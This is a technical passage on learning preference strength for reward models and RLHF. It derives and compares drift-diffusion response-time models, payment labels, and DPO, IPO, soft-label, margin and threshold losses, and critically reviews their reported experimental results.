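Graded labels are the cheapest explicit method, and they contain some information about strength of preference. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated a larger share of their clear preferences than of their slight ones. But annotators use the grades differently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) notes that even annotators who agree on the better answer may give inconsistent scores. The steps of the scale may also be unequal, so we can't treat "much better" as a fixed multiple of "slightly better".

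Comparing the strengths of two preferences avoids the need for a shared scale. Suppes and Winet (1955) based a formal theory of utility on such comparisons in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*. Economists at the time mostly treated utility as ordinal, and Baccelli and Mongin (2016) read Suppes's work as a departure from that view. One proposed experiment gives a housewife a toaster and a floor waxer. She may trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender, but not both. Her choice shows which trade she considers the bigger improvement.

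Suppes and Winet list eleven axioms for judgments about which of two preference gaps is larger. One is that gaps add up. Suppose y is between x and z, and w is between u and v. If the gap from x to y is no larger than that from u to w, and y to z is no larger than w to v, then x to z is no larger than u to v. Another axiom is that every two options have a midpoint. Given the axioms, we can measure a gap by counting how many equal smaller gaps fit into it, which gives an interval scale. A finite set of options can't contain all the midpoints, so real data only give bounds on the ratios between gaps. The bounds become tighter as the number of options grows.

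The housewife's trade has a direct equivalent for language models. An annotator sees the worse answers to two prompts and can replace one of them with the better answer to that prompt. Nearly everyone would replace dangerous medical advice before an answer with a spelling mistake, which shows which preference is stronger. Choice rates lack this information. The method assumes that the value of one replacement doesn't depend on the other, which is plausible for unrelated prompts but less so for two steps of the same task.

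Chittepu and colleagues turn these comparisons into a training loss. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, they minimize

−ln σ(Δ_AB − Δ_CD)

The weaker pair's reward difference serves as a target margin for the stronger pair. This margin is held fixed during each update, because otherwise training could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

They tested the loss with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by language models, and treated the score gaps as the true strengths. One version compared every preference with two weaker ones, so each preference was the stronger one equally often. The other drew pairs of preferences at random, so strong preferences were more often the stronger of the pair. The results below are for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, with win rates measured using a larger reward model.

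| Training method | Test pairs in the right order | Correlation with true gaps | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | n/a |
| True gaps as target margins | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| Each preference equally often the stronger | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% |
| Random pairs of preferences | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% |

The method that ordered the most pairs correctly had the lowest correlation with the true gaps. It got more of the weak preferences right but fewer of the strong ones, and it produced worse answers than the random version. Ordering accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether a method captures strength of preference.

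In a second experiment, GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences instead. With 5,000 preferences, the random version beat plain DPO 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for the true gaps. No person made the comparisons in either experiment, so although the results show that strength rankings are useful for training, they don't show that annotators can provide them reliably.

### How response time relates to strength

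People usually take longer to choose between options they value about equally. The drift-diffusion model explains this by assuming that a judge gathers evidence about outputs A and B until there is enough to decide. The evidence W starts at 0 and changes by v per unit of time on average, where v is the value of A minus the value of B. Random noise adds a variance of 1 per unit of time. The judge picks A when W reaches b and B when W reaches −b, so a larger b means a more cautious judge.

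We can derive the choice probability P from the quantity e^(−2vW). It starts at 1, and its average stays at 1 because the effects of the drift and the noise on it cancel exactly. When the judge decides, W is either b or −b, so

P·e^(−2bv) + (1 − P)·e^(2bv) = 1, which gives P = σ(2bv)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with Δ = 2bv. Without response times, we therefore can't tell whether a large Δ comes from a large difference in value or from a cautious judge.

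The average time follows from a second calculation. Evidence grows by v per unit of time, so its average at the end is v times the average time. That average is also bP − b(1 − P). Setting the two equal gives

average time = b(2P − 1)/v

or v = b(2P − 1)/average time. A strong preference is one with consistent, quick choices. The table shows the model's predictions for b = 1. The last column is the number of untimed choices that contain as much information about v as one timed choice, if we know b.

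| Value difference v | Picks A | Average time | Untimed choices per timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | about 190 |

The choice rate barely changes between v = 2 and v = 4, but the average response time falls by half. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product. Their choices contain little information about how much they dislike each product, but a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis prove in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) that, for linear rewards, the error of an estimate based only on choices grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their estimate, which also uses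 response times, grows only polynomially. Their experiments, including one on half a million generated images, used response times simulated from the same model.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, also provide some evidence from an experiment in which real people chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They fitted the model to 100 choices per person and predicted another 40 with an average error rate of 6%. Including response times improved the predictions and made people appear more patient than they did when the model used only their choices.

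If we don't trust the drift-diffusion formulas, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues offer a measure with weaker assumptions. It needs repeated choices, symmetric noise, and response times that get shorter as the momentary difference between the options grows. Suppose someone picks z over x 80% of the time. The momentary difference is then below zero on 20% of occasions, so by symmetry it is above twice its average on another 20%. Those occasions produce the quickest quarter of the choices of z (20% out of 80%), so the 25th percentile of the times for choosing z corresponds to twice the average difference. For a pair with a 60% choice rate, the same argument gives the 67th percentile. The pair with the shorter time at its percentile has the larger average difference, even if impressions of one pair are noisier than those of the other.

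Response time still doesn't measure what is at stake. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues observe that people spend the most time on decisions where the options differ least in value, because close values take longer to tell apart. An obvious spelling mistake is easy to spot, so people will probably choose the corrected answer at least as quickly as they reject bad medical advice. Response times can separate choice rates of 98% and 99.97%, but they probably can't show that the bad medical advice matters more than the spelling mistake, which choice rates also fail to show.

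Response times are also hard to interpret for text. The recorded time includes the time an annotator needs to take in the options before weighing them, which Sawarni and colleagues note may depend on the text. An annotator who reads two 400-word answers spends most of the recorded time reading. A developer should check whether times still vary with how close the choice is after accounting for length and annotator.

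### Response times in a mixed population

Response times could also help with the earlier pooling example, where a majority with a mild preference for A outvoted a minority with a strong preference for B. In the drift-diffusion model, the minority would answer much faster. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times make it possible to recover the average difference, even if every annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice.

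Their estimator gives each choice a weight that depends on how long it took, counts choices of B as negative, and takes the average. For b = 1, the weight is 3 for a choice after 0.25 units of time, 1 after 0.5, and about 0.16 after 1. This is the only smooth weighting whose expected result equals v for every v. For a mixed population, the expected result is therefore the average v. In the example, with enough judgments, the estimate would approach the true lead of 0.8 for B. This removes the worst-case loss of average utility that Gölz and colleagues proved for choice data.

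The main assumption is that all annotators have the same b. At v = 1, an annotator with b = 2 takes 2.5 times as long on average as one with b = 1, so the estimator would mistake a careful annotator for an indifferent one. This would shift the average towards people who click quickly. Echenique and colleagues estimate the common b from the data, using a formula that gives the most weight to the fastest responses. On a paid annotation platform, many of the fastest responses probably come from people who haven't read the answers.

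The researchers tested their method on 98 participants' choices between payment today and payment later. They treated each choice as anonymous and tried to recover the participants' average preference. The direction of their estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target (1 means a perfect match), compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley-Terry. The improvement is consistent but small, since Bradley-Terry was already close, and nobody has yet shown a similar result for chatbot answers.

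### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum motivate the use of payments with an impossibility theorem. No algorithm can always select the best model from data that records only which answer is better for each prompt. The proof uses two models, one better on the first prompt and the other better on the second, and two developers who agree about which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their datasets are identical, so any algorithm selects the same model for both developers, and that model is the wrong choice for one of them.

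The theorem assumes that the labels are free of noise, so each label gives only the sign of a preference. It doesn't rule out learning strength from choice rates, which contain more than the sign if we know how the noise works. To argue against this approach, Whitfill and Slocum rely on the spelling example and the fact that most pairs have a single label. The problem also arises only when improving results on one prompt makes results on another worse. This happened in one DPO run, where 27 of 100 validation prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with.

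Five labelers stated the most they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, giving over 25,000 judgments in total. For some of the data, labelers instead rated improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1. One labeler gave 6.34 for replacing an error message with a proper list of data structures, and 0.13 for a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family". On a small separate set, the labelers agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

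Treating the amounts as strengths of preference assumes that $5 is worth five times as much as $1 to the labeler. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, which assumes that all labelers have similarly strong preferences overall. Suppes and Winet had proposed a more cautious method, which compares the amounts one person would pay for two improvements and assumes only that the person would pay more for the larger one. The amounts then only rank the improvements, and doubling or squaring all the amounts doesn't change the ranking.

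### Checking the payment results

Whitfill and Slocum tested whether payments add information by training one model on the choices with DPO and another on the payments, fitting its implicit reward differences to the stated amounts. The second model's squared error in predicting held-out payments was 55.92% lower than the first's. They conclude that the payments contain information about preference strength that Bradley-Terry doesn't capture.

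This comparison favours the payment model, because it learned the scale of the payments in training and the DPO model did not. The paper rescales the payments to match the standard deviation from Bradley-Terry models, but it describes no step that multiplies each model's predictions by the factor that minimizes their error. Matching the standard deviations does not make the comparison fair. Suppose both models' predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the payments, and the predictions and payments all average zero. If the DPO predictions vary as much as the payments, their squared error equals the variance of the payments. A model trained to minimize squared error makes predictions half as large, which lowers the error by 25% without any additional information.

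If the DPO predictions and the payments have equal standard deviations, this effect can't exceed 50%, so it would not explain the whole gap. But if the predictions had twice the standard deviation of the payments, the effect would lower the error by 75% in the same example. Comparing correlations, or refitting a multiplier for each model, would remove the problem.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that Bradley-Terry implies a logistic distribution of strengths, and they count the payments' sharper peak and thinner tails as evidence against the model. But Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise only in repeated judgments of the same pair, and the model lets the true differences vary across pairs in any way. If these differences followed a wide normal distribution, the payments would look nearly normal, with thinner tails than a logistic curve, even if Bradley-Terry held exactly for every pair.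 A proper test would need many payments for the same pair, but the training data has only one for each pair.

The tests of the resulting models are better evidence. In the first, labelers chose between two whole models that differed on three prompts. Training on payments selected the labeler's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for DPO. Where the two methods disagreed, training on payments made the right choice in 44 of 48 cases. Payments therefore predict the trade-offs that the same people make, as a measure of strength should. The results call for some caution because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

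They then trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the real payments:

| Test | DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The payment model was no better overall, but it got more of the important pairs right and fewer of the stylistic ones, which is the expected effect of strength data. However, the accuracy rates are close to chance, and the results have no error bars.

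### Using strength signals only as rankings

*ResponseRank* cautiously uses strength signals only to rank comparisons. It groups comparisons whose signals should be comparable, then ranks each group from the strongest preference to the weakest. Grouping by annotator, for example, avoids comparing a slow annotator's response times with a fast annotator's.

The loss treats each ranking as a series of choices. For two comparisons, where Δ₁ belongs to the stronger preference and Δ₂ to the weaker, the probability of the ranking is

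[e^Δ₁ / (e^Δ₁ + e^Δ₂ + 1)] × [e^Δ₂ / (e^Δ₂ + 1)]

The 1 represents an artificial comparison with a difference of zero, which is always ranked last. Ranking it last pushes both differences above zero, so the chosen outputs score higher, while the first factor pushes Δ₁ above Δ₂. With a single comparison in the group, the formula becomes e^Δ/(e^Δ + 1), which is the Bradley-Terry probability. Developers can therefore mix pairs with and without a strength signal. But with larger groups, the differences must fit the strength ranking as well as the choices, so σ(Δ) may no longer be a good estimate of the choice probability.

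The paper introduces the Pearson distance correlation to measure success. For random pairs of items, it correlates the absolute size of the true difference with the absolute size of the predicted one. A correlation of 1 means perfect recovery of the distances and 0 means none. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the correlation, so it avoids the problem with the payment comparison. It also differs from a test of ranking. Taking the square roots of the four scores in the first section (0, 0.85, 1 and 2.7) kept their order, but the distance correlation between the old and new scores is only 0.77. The metric requires the true values, which real preference data don't include.

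In simulations with known values and artificial response times, *ResponseRank* matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. It also recovered distances and predicted choices better. Shuffling the response times removed much of the benefit, so much of the gain came from the information they carried. A rival method that assumed a fixed formula for converting response time to preference strength did worse than plain Bradley-Terry when annotators' speeds differed.

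The results on real language data depended on the signal. The experiments used the MultiPref data and tested the reward models on RewardBench 2.

- Ranking pairs by how many annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. It matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.
- Ranking by whether annotators called their preference slight or clear raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
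- Ranking by response time did poorly, perhaps because the recorded times included answering further questions about each pair.

The one clear success used agreement between annotators, which is a choice rate estimated from four people. Agreement can't distinguish the spelling mistake from the medical advice any better than Bradley-Terry can with repeated labels. The experiment shows that information about which pairs are clear-cut improves reward models, but the two signals that might have added information beyond choice rates gave little or no improvement.

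## Training on soft and graded labels

The loss function a developer chooses for vote shares or graded preferences determines what the learned reward difference Δ means. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting Δ can be 0.20, 0.66, 0.85, 1.00 or 1.43 depending on the loss, and only 0.85 is the log-odds of 70%.

### The difference that minimizes each loss

Suppose a share p of annotators prefer A, and the reward model is free to give the pair any difference. The ordinary logistic loss is

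−p ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p) ln σ(−Δ)

As in the first section, its minimum lies where σ(Δ) = p, so Δ = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Label smoothing keeps this loss but changes every label of 1 to 1 − ε and every label of 0 to ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.1. The average label is then p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which is closer to one half than p is, and Δ is the log-odds of p′.

A squared loss has a numerical target for Δ, which is 1/(2τ) for each vote for A and −1/(2τ) for each vote for B. The squared error is smallest at the average of the targets:

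p/(2τ) − (1 − p)/(2τ) = (p − ½)/τ

With a hinge loss, each vote for A adds a loss of max(0, g − Δ) and each vote for B adds max(0, g + Δ), where Δ is A's reward minus B's and g is a fixed gap. If p is the share of votes for A, then between −g and g, raising Δ by one unit lowers the average loss by p through the votes for A and raises it by 1 − p through the votes for B. Any majority for A therefore pushes Δ to g, whether it is 51% or 99%.

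The last variant puts a target margin m into the logistic loss:

−p ln σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p) ln σ(−Δ − m)

Setting the slope to zero and writing x for e^Δ gives a quadratic equation:

(1 − p)x² − (2p − 1)e^m·x − p = 0

For p = 0.7 and m = 1, this is 0.3x² − 1.087x − 0.7 = 0. The positive solution is x = 4.18, so Δ = 1.43.

| Loss | Minimizing Δ | p = 70% | p = 90% | p = 100% | σ(Δ) at p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
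| Logistic | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.85 | 2.20 | no finite value | 70% |
| Logistic, labels smoothed with ε = 0.1 | log-odds of p′ | 0.66 | 1.52 | 2.20 | 66% |
| Squared, τ = 1 | (p − ½)/τ | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 55% |
| Hinge, gap of 1 | 1, with the sign of p − ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 or more | 73% |
| Logistic, target margin of 1 | ln x, from the quadratic | 1.43 | 3.10 | no finite value | 81% |

Applying σ to the learned difference recovers the true 70% only with the plain logistic loss. With a target margin of 1 the result is 81%, and with a margin of 3 it is 96%. The loss also changes the ratio between differences: the difference for a 90% preference is 2.6 times the difference for a 70% preference under the logistic loss, twice as large under the squared loss, and the same size under the hinge loss.

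The target margin distorts the probability because the terms for the two possible preferences don't add up to 1. At Δ = 1.43 and m = 1, σ(Δ − m) is 61% and σ(−Δ − m) is 8%. In Rao and Kupper's model of ties, which uses the same two terms, the missing 31% is the chance of a tie. When a developer trains with a margin on data without ties, no outcome in the data corresponds to that 31%, so the fitted Δ is larger to compensate.

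### Unanimous labels and IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced the squared loss in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and called their method identity preference optimization (IPO). Like DPO, IPO trains the policy directly. Its Δ is the change in the log-odds of A against B relative to the reference model, without DPO's factor β. IPO uses τ instead of β to weight the KL penalty.

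Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues worried about unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers A to B, the logistic loss pushes the reward difference Δ towards infinity. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by exp(Δ/β), so with an infinite Δ it never produces B, however large the KL penalty's coefficient β is. A pair with only one label has the same effect, even if people would disagree about it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF with a separate reward model suffers less because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores from reaching the extremes. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

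With β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the reference odds by nearly 5,000 for a 70% preference and by an unlimited amount for a unanimous one. With τ = 0.1, IPO multiplies them by e² ≈ 7 for a 70% preference and by e⁵ ≈ 148 for a unanimous one.

IPO also weights choice probabilities differently. On the log-odds scale, raising a choice rate from 98% to 99% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. On IPO's scale, every percentage point counts equally, so Δ measures how many more people choose A.

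With more than two outputs, IPO's difference for a pair is the difference between the two outputs' average win rates, divided by τ, instead of (p − ½)/τ. This is close to a Borda count, so near-duplicates can reverse IPO's ranking even though IPO does not use the Bradley-Terry formula. In the earlier example where 70% prefer A to B, adding output C lowers IPO's difference from 0.20 to 0.03 (at τ = 1), and adding a paraphrase of C lowers it to −0.05, which ranks B above A.

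The experiments in the paper are small. One uses a dataset that compares each pair of three outputs once, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. DPO ended up always choosing A at every value of τ tested, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when τ was large.

But IPO's penalty doesn't always determine a single best policy, as the paper's appendix describes. Suppose the reference model produces three outputs equally often and the data only compare the first two. With a 70% preference and τ = 1, the loss is lowest whenever the policy's odds between those two are e^0.2, or about 55 to 45. Policies with probabilities of 55%, 45% and 0% or 0.55%, 0.45% and 99% both satisfy this. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that data almost always leave the best policy undetermined in this way, so the KL term fails for IPO as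 well. This is a serious objection for language models, since a dataset contains a tiny fraction of the possible answers to any prompt.

### Soft labels from votes and AI judges

Developers can also avoid infinite differences by giving each pair a soft label p̂ and using it in place of p in the logistic loss. The best Δ is then the log-odds of p̂, just as if they had trained on all the individual votes. When used with DPO, this method is called conservative DPO.

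Vote shares are the most obvious soft labels, but they are coarse when votes are few. Three annotators can produce only shares of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. A two-to-one vote gives Δ = 0.69, and a unanimous vote still gives no finite Δ.

An AI judge can supply finer labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses Google's PaLM 2-L language model as the judge. The model receives a prompt with two numbered answers, and the soft label comes from the probabilities it assigns to "(1)" and "(2)" as the better one. The label is averaged over both orders of presentation because such judges tend to favour the answer in a particular position. A 70% label describes one model's uncertainty, and finding out whether 70 in 100 people would choose the same answer requires asking people.

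Label smoothing uses soft labels with the same uncertainty for every pair. This makes sense if, for example, each pair has a right answer, annotators get it wrong 10% of the time, and the dataset has one label per pair. If both answers were equally likely to be right beforehand, each label has a 90% chance of being correct, so 0.9 is a reasonable target.

Label smoothing makes less sense when the reward model can average over many labels for the same or similar pairs, because the observed share already includes the mistakes. Suppose everyone really prefers A but 10% of the labels are wrong. The observed share is 90%, and smoothing lowers it to 82%, which counts the mistakes twice. Christiano and colleagues' formula with random answers also assumes that annotators make mistakes, but it raises Δ and is meant to recover what people would have chosen without those mistakes, whereas smoothing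 lowers Δ to guard against overconfidence.

### Grades turned into probabilities

Some developers turn graded preferences into soft labels, as Apple did for its language models. *Beyond Binary Preferences* describes the approach as assigning a probability to each grade, for example 95% for "significantly better", 85% for "better", 75% for "slightly better" and 65% for "negligibly better". The corresponding log-odds are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62.

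Soft labels based on grades treat the strength of a preference as if it were the probability of choosing an answer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, told annotators to mark an answer as slightly better if the differences were minor, and to prefer the shorter answer if everything else was equal. If two answers differ only slightly, in length, annotators who follow these instructions will all choose the shorter one and call it slightly better. The choice rate is then close to 100%, but a soft label based on the grade would be 75%. Conversely, if 60% of annotators call A much better and 40% call B much better, every grade is strong but only 60% of annotators choose A.

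*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* uses the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(gap), to convert the gap between two numerical quality scores into a target probability. The result depends on the scale of the scores. If a judge gives two answers 9 and 8 out of 10, the target is σ(1), or 73%. If the same judge gives them 90 and 80 out of 100, the target is σ(10), or 99.995%. The developer therefore has to choose a multiplier k and use σ(k × gap).

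The logistic loss then undoes the conversion. The Δ that minimizes the loss is the log-odds of σ(k × gap), which is k × gap, so the learned difference is the judge's quality gap multiplied by k. That may be what a developer wants for training a policy, if the quality scores are a good measure of strength. But σ(Δ) is then not a forecast of how people will choose, even though the training target looked like a probability.

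### Target margins as a measure of strength

For Llama 2 (2023), Meta used grades as target margins, so that scores would be further apart when the preference was stronger. It experimented with a margin of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".

The learned differences don't match the target margins. With one label per pair, regularization again determines where Δ stops growing. Under the simple penalty from the earlier section, with λ = 0.01, Δ settles at 3.4 without a margin, 4.1 with a margin of 1, and 5.8 with a margin of 3. Tripling the margin from 1 to 3 multiplies the learned difference by only 1.4.

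*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) added target margins to DPO and gave them a probabilistic interpretation. If each answer's perceived value is its score plus Gumbel noise, as in the derivation of the Bradley-Terry model, then σ(Δ − m) is the probability that the preferred answer's perceived value exceeds the other's by more than m. Training maximizes this probability for every pair.

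In most of their experiments, the margin is the logarithm of a gap between two quality scores. If the gap is q, the loss becomes

−ln σ(Δ − ln q) = ln(1 + q·e^(−Δ))

When the quality gap q is below 1, the logarithmic margin is negative, so the loss can be small even when the preferred answer scores lower. The loss approaches zero as q does, so pairs with a tiny quality gap hardly affect training. The margin therefore works largely as a weight on each pair.

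Amini and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the preferences and the gaps. They varied β and looked for runs that no other run beat on both positive sentiment and closeness to the reference model. All of these runs used a margin when trained on 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66% did with 7,500 pairs. In a second task, reducing toxic text with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, plain DPO barely reduced toxicity, while DPO with margins cut it nearly in half.

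These are good results for small datasets, but in the film-review task the classifier that supplied the gaps also judged the outputs, so the margins gave the policy extra information about how it would be scored. A third experiment avoided this by using human quality scores of summaries for the margins and GPT-4 as the judge. The version with margins beat plain DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. With 100 prompts at each temperature, the standard error is about five percentage points, so only the 62% result shows a clear advantage.

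### Comparing the losses on the same answers

Ways of using preference strength are hard to compare when each needs a different dataset. Wang and colleagues solved this with HelpSteer2, whose annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 and also compared the two answers to each prompt on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". Three to five people judged most pairs. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar comparison grades and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs where those three grades differed by more than two steps and the 22% where the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

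They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in four ways. One was regression, which predicts an answer's helpfulness rating with a squared loss. The other three were Bradley-Terry models, with the plain loss, with target margins of 1, 2 and 3, and with a new scaled loss that multiplies the plain loss by the grade:

−m ln σ(Δ)

If everyone who judges a pair reports the same strength of preference, the multiplier m doesn't change the best Δ. But if 70% call A slightly better (m = 1) and 30% call B much better (m = 3), the weighted votes are 0.7 × 1 for A and 0.3 × 3 for B, so the best Δ is ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25. B gets the higher reward because the minority reports a stronger preference, and σ(Δ) predicts that A is chosen 44% of the time, although 70% of judges choose it.

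Scaling and margins also differ in which pairs they emphasize during training. The table gives the steepness of each loss, which is how strongly it pushes Δ up, for a pair that annotators graded "much better".

| Current Δ | Plain | Target margin of 3 | Scaled by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The scaled loss mostly corrects strong preferences that the model ranks in the wrong order. The margin loss still pushes strongly to widen the reward difference at Δ = 3, where the model is already correct and confident. Wang and colleagues suspect that such high losses on correct predictions could do harm.

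They tested accuracy on RewardBench, which has 2,985 comparisons. They also trained each Bradley-Terry model a second time, starting from the finished regression model.

| Training method | Starting from Llama | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | n/a |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Target margins | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled loss | 92.7% | 93.7% |

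The scaled loss was the best Bradley-Terry method both times, and target margins were no better than ignoring the grades in the first comparison. But the gaps are small, and regression and the scaled loss are practically tied. The sampling error at this level of accuracy is at least half a percentage point, and the researchers chose each model's checkpoint by its score on the same benchmark. The policies they trained with the three Bradley-Terry losses in DPO were also very close, scoring 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on the Arena-Hard benchmark. Because the researchers had removed the most contested pairs, the experiment tests the use of preference strength where annotators mostly agree, and the results don't cover split votes.

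The models' scores differ far more than their accuracies. The regression model's scores stay roughly between 0 and 4, and a difference of 1 means one step on the helpfulness scale. The best Bradley-Terry model scored RewardBench answers from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer with a score of −15 was as likely to be preferred as rejected.

### When a better fit gives worse text

Soft labels should give more accurate differences than binary ones, so one might expect them to give better policies. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* found otherwise. Its experiments compare ordinary DPO, soft-label DPO and a new method that multiplies the difference by 2p̂ − 1:

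−ln σ((2p̂ − 1)Δ)

A soft label of 70% multiplies Δ by 0.4, and one of 50% removes the pair from training. Unlike in soft-label DPO, no finite Δ minimizes this loss when p̂ is above one half. The soft label only controls how strongly each pair affects training, and the final Δ does not estimate a choice probability.

The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small language model, and used PaLM 2-L to write reference answers and compare the small model's answers with them. The two columns below cover conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness data and plans for everyday tasks, such as going to see a film. Many pairs in the planning data have only moderately confident labels.

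| Training method | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, planning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, binary labels | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| DPO, soft labels | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| DPO, difference multiplied by 2p̂ − 1 | 88.9% | 85.5% |
| IPO, binary labels | 91.1% | 56.2% |
| IPO, soft labels | 90.2% | 55.2% |

Against GPT-4's plans, the drop from binary to soft labels was even larger, from 66.2% to 35.7%. Yet soft-label DPO was the best of the three DPO methods at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer. Ordinary DPO predicted 94.0% of preferences correctly on pairs like those in training, but only 61.6% when one plan came from GPT-4.

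The paper attributes this to the difference between predicting preferences and writing text. The models wrote by always choosing the most likely next word, so their text depends on which outputs are most likely under the policy. Suppose the reference model produces B ten times as often as A, and 70% of people prefer A. With β = 1, the correct reward difference of 0.85 changes the odds of A to B from 1:10 to 2.3:10, so B is still more likely. Binary labels exaggerate the preference, which can make A more likely than B.

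The same pattern appeared in an artificial problem with 100 possible actions, some of which were poor but common in the data. The soft-label policy put its highest probability among these poor actions, while the other two methods favoured better ones.

So the soft labels may not be at fault. A correctly sized difference may be too small to outweigh the reference model's existing tendencies at a given β, and a smaller β would increase its effect. The paper plots win rates at different values of β only for ordinary DPO and the new method, so the plot doesn't show how well soft-label DPO does when β is tuned for it. PaLM 2-L supplied the labels and the answers that the policies were compared against, and it also judged the comparisons, so the win rates measure how well each policy does by that one model's judgments. IPO's results vary so much between the two tasks that its theoretical advantage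 doesn't guarantee better text.

### Learning the boundaries between grades

All the methods above require the developer to choose a numerical value for each grade. *Beyond Binary Preferences* instead estimates the values from the data. It assumes that an annotator perceives the reward difference with logistic noise and picks a grade by comparing the perceived difference with several thresholds. This extends Rao and Kupper's model, which uses one threshold for ties.

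Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and Δ is 1. The perceived difference exceeds 3 with probability σ(1 − 3) ≈ 12%, so 12% of annotators say "much better". It falls between 1.5 and 3 for 26%, who say "better", and between 0.5 and 1.5 for 24%, who say "slightly better". Another 20% see no real difference, and the remaining 18% prefer the other answer. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to make the observed grades as likely as possible.

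Unlike margins and made-up probabilities, this is a proper model of how grades arise. It has a testable weakness, though. One noisy quantity determines both the choice and the grade, and the noise is the same for every pair, so the model has trouble when everyone calls one answer in a pair slightly better but grades for other pairs with similar differences are widely scattered. The rule about preferring the shorter answer could easily produce such unanimous pairs. The model also treats a label of 0 as a perceived tie, which is doubtful in HelpSteer2, one of the two training datasets. Its annotators could not mark two answers as equally good, so a 0 comes from grades that disagreed and averaged to about zero.

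On RewardBench, the best loss depended on the language model. These are average accuracies after training on HelpSteer2.

| Loss | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target margins | 80.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% |
| Scaled | 75.7% | 80.0% | 78.1% |
| Soft labels from grades | 72.2% | 69.4% | 80.7% |
| Learned thresholds | 84.3% | 77.9% | 76.8% |

A different method performs best in each column of the table, and every number comes from a single training run. Learned thresholds performed best in more of the paper's comparisons than any other method, but the table gives little reason to expect the same for a new model.

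To test robustness, the researchers moved every training label one step up or down at random. The Llama model's accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They take this as a sign that the method tolerates careless grading. It also suggests that the exact grade contributes little to getting the order right.

Predicting the grades themselves is a better test of strength. On 448 unseen HelpSteer2 pairs, the model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. The best figures for the older losses, with thresholds added after training, were 16.1% and 48.7%. But the researchers fitted those thresholds on the pairs they had used to train the reward models, and using separate pairs would have been fairer. Reward differences are usually larger on training pairs than on new ones, so the thresholds were probably too far apart for the test.

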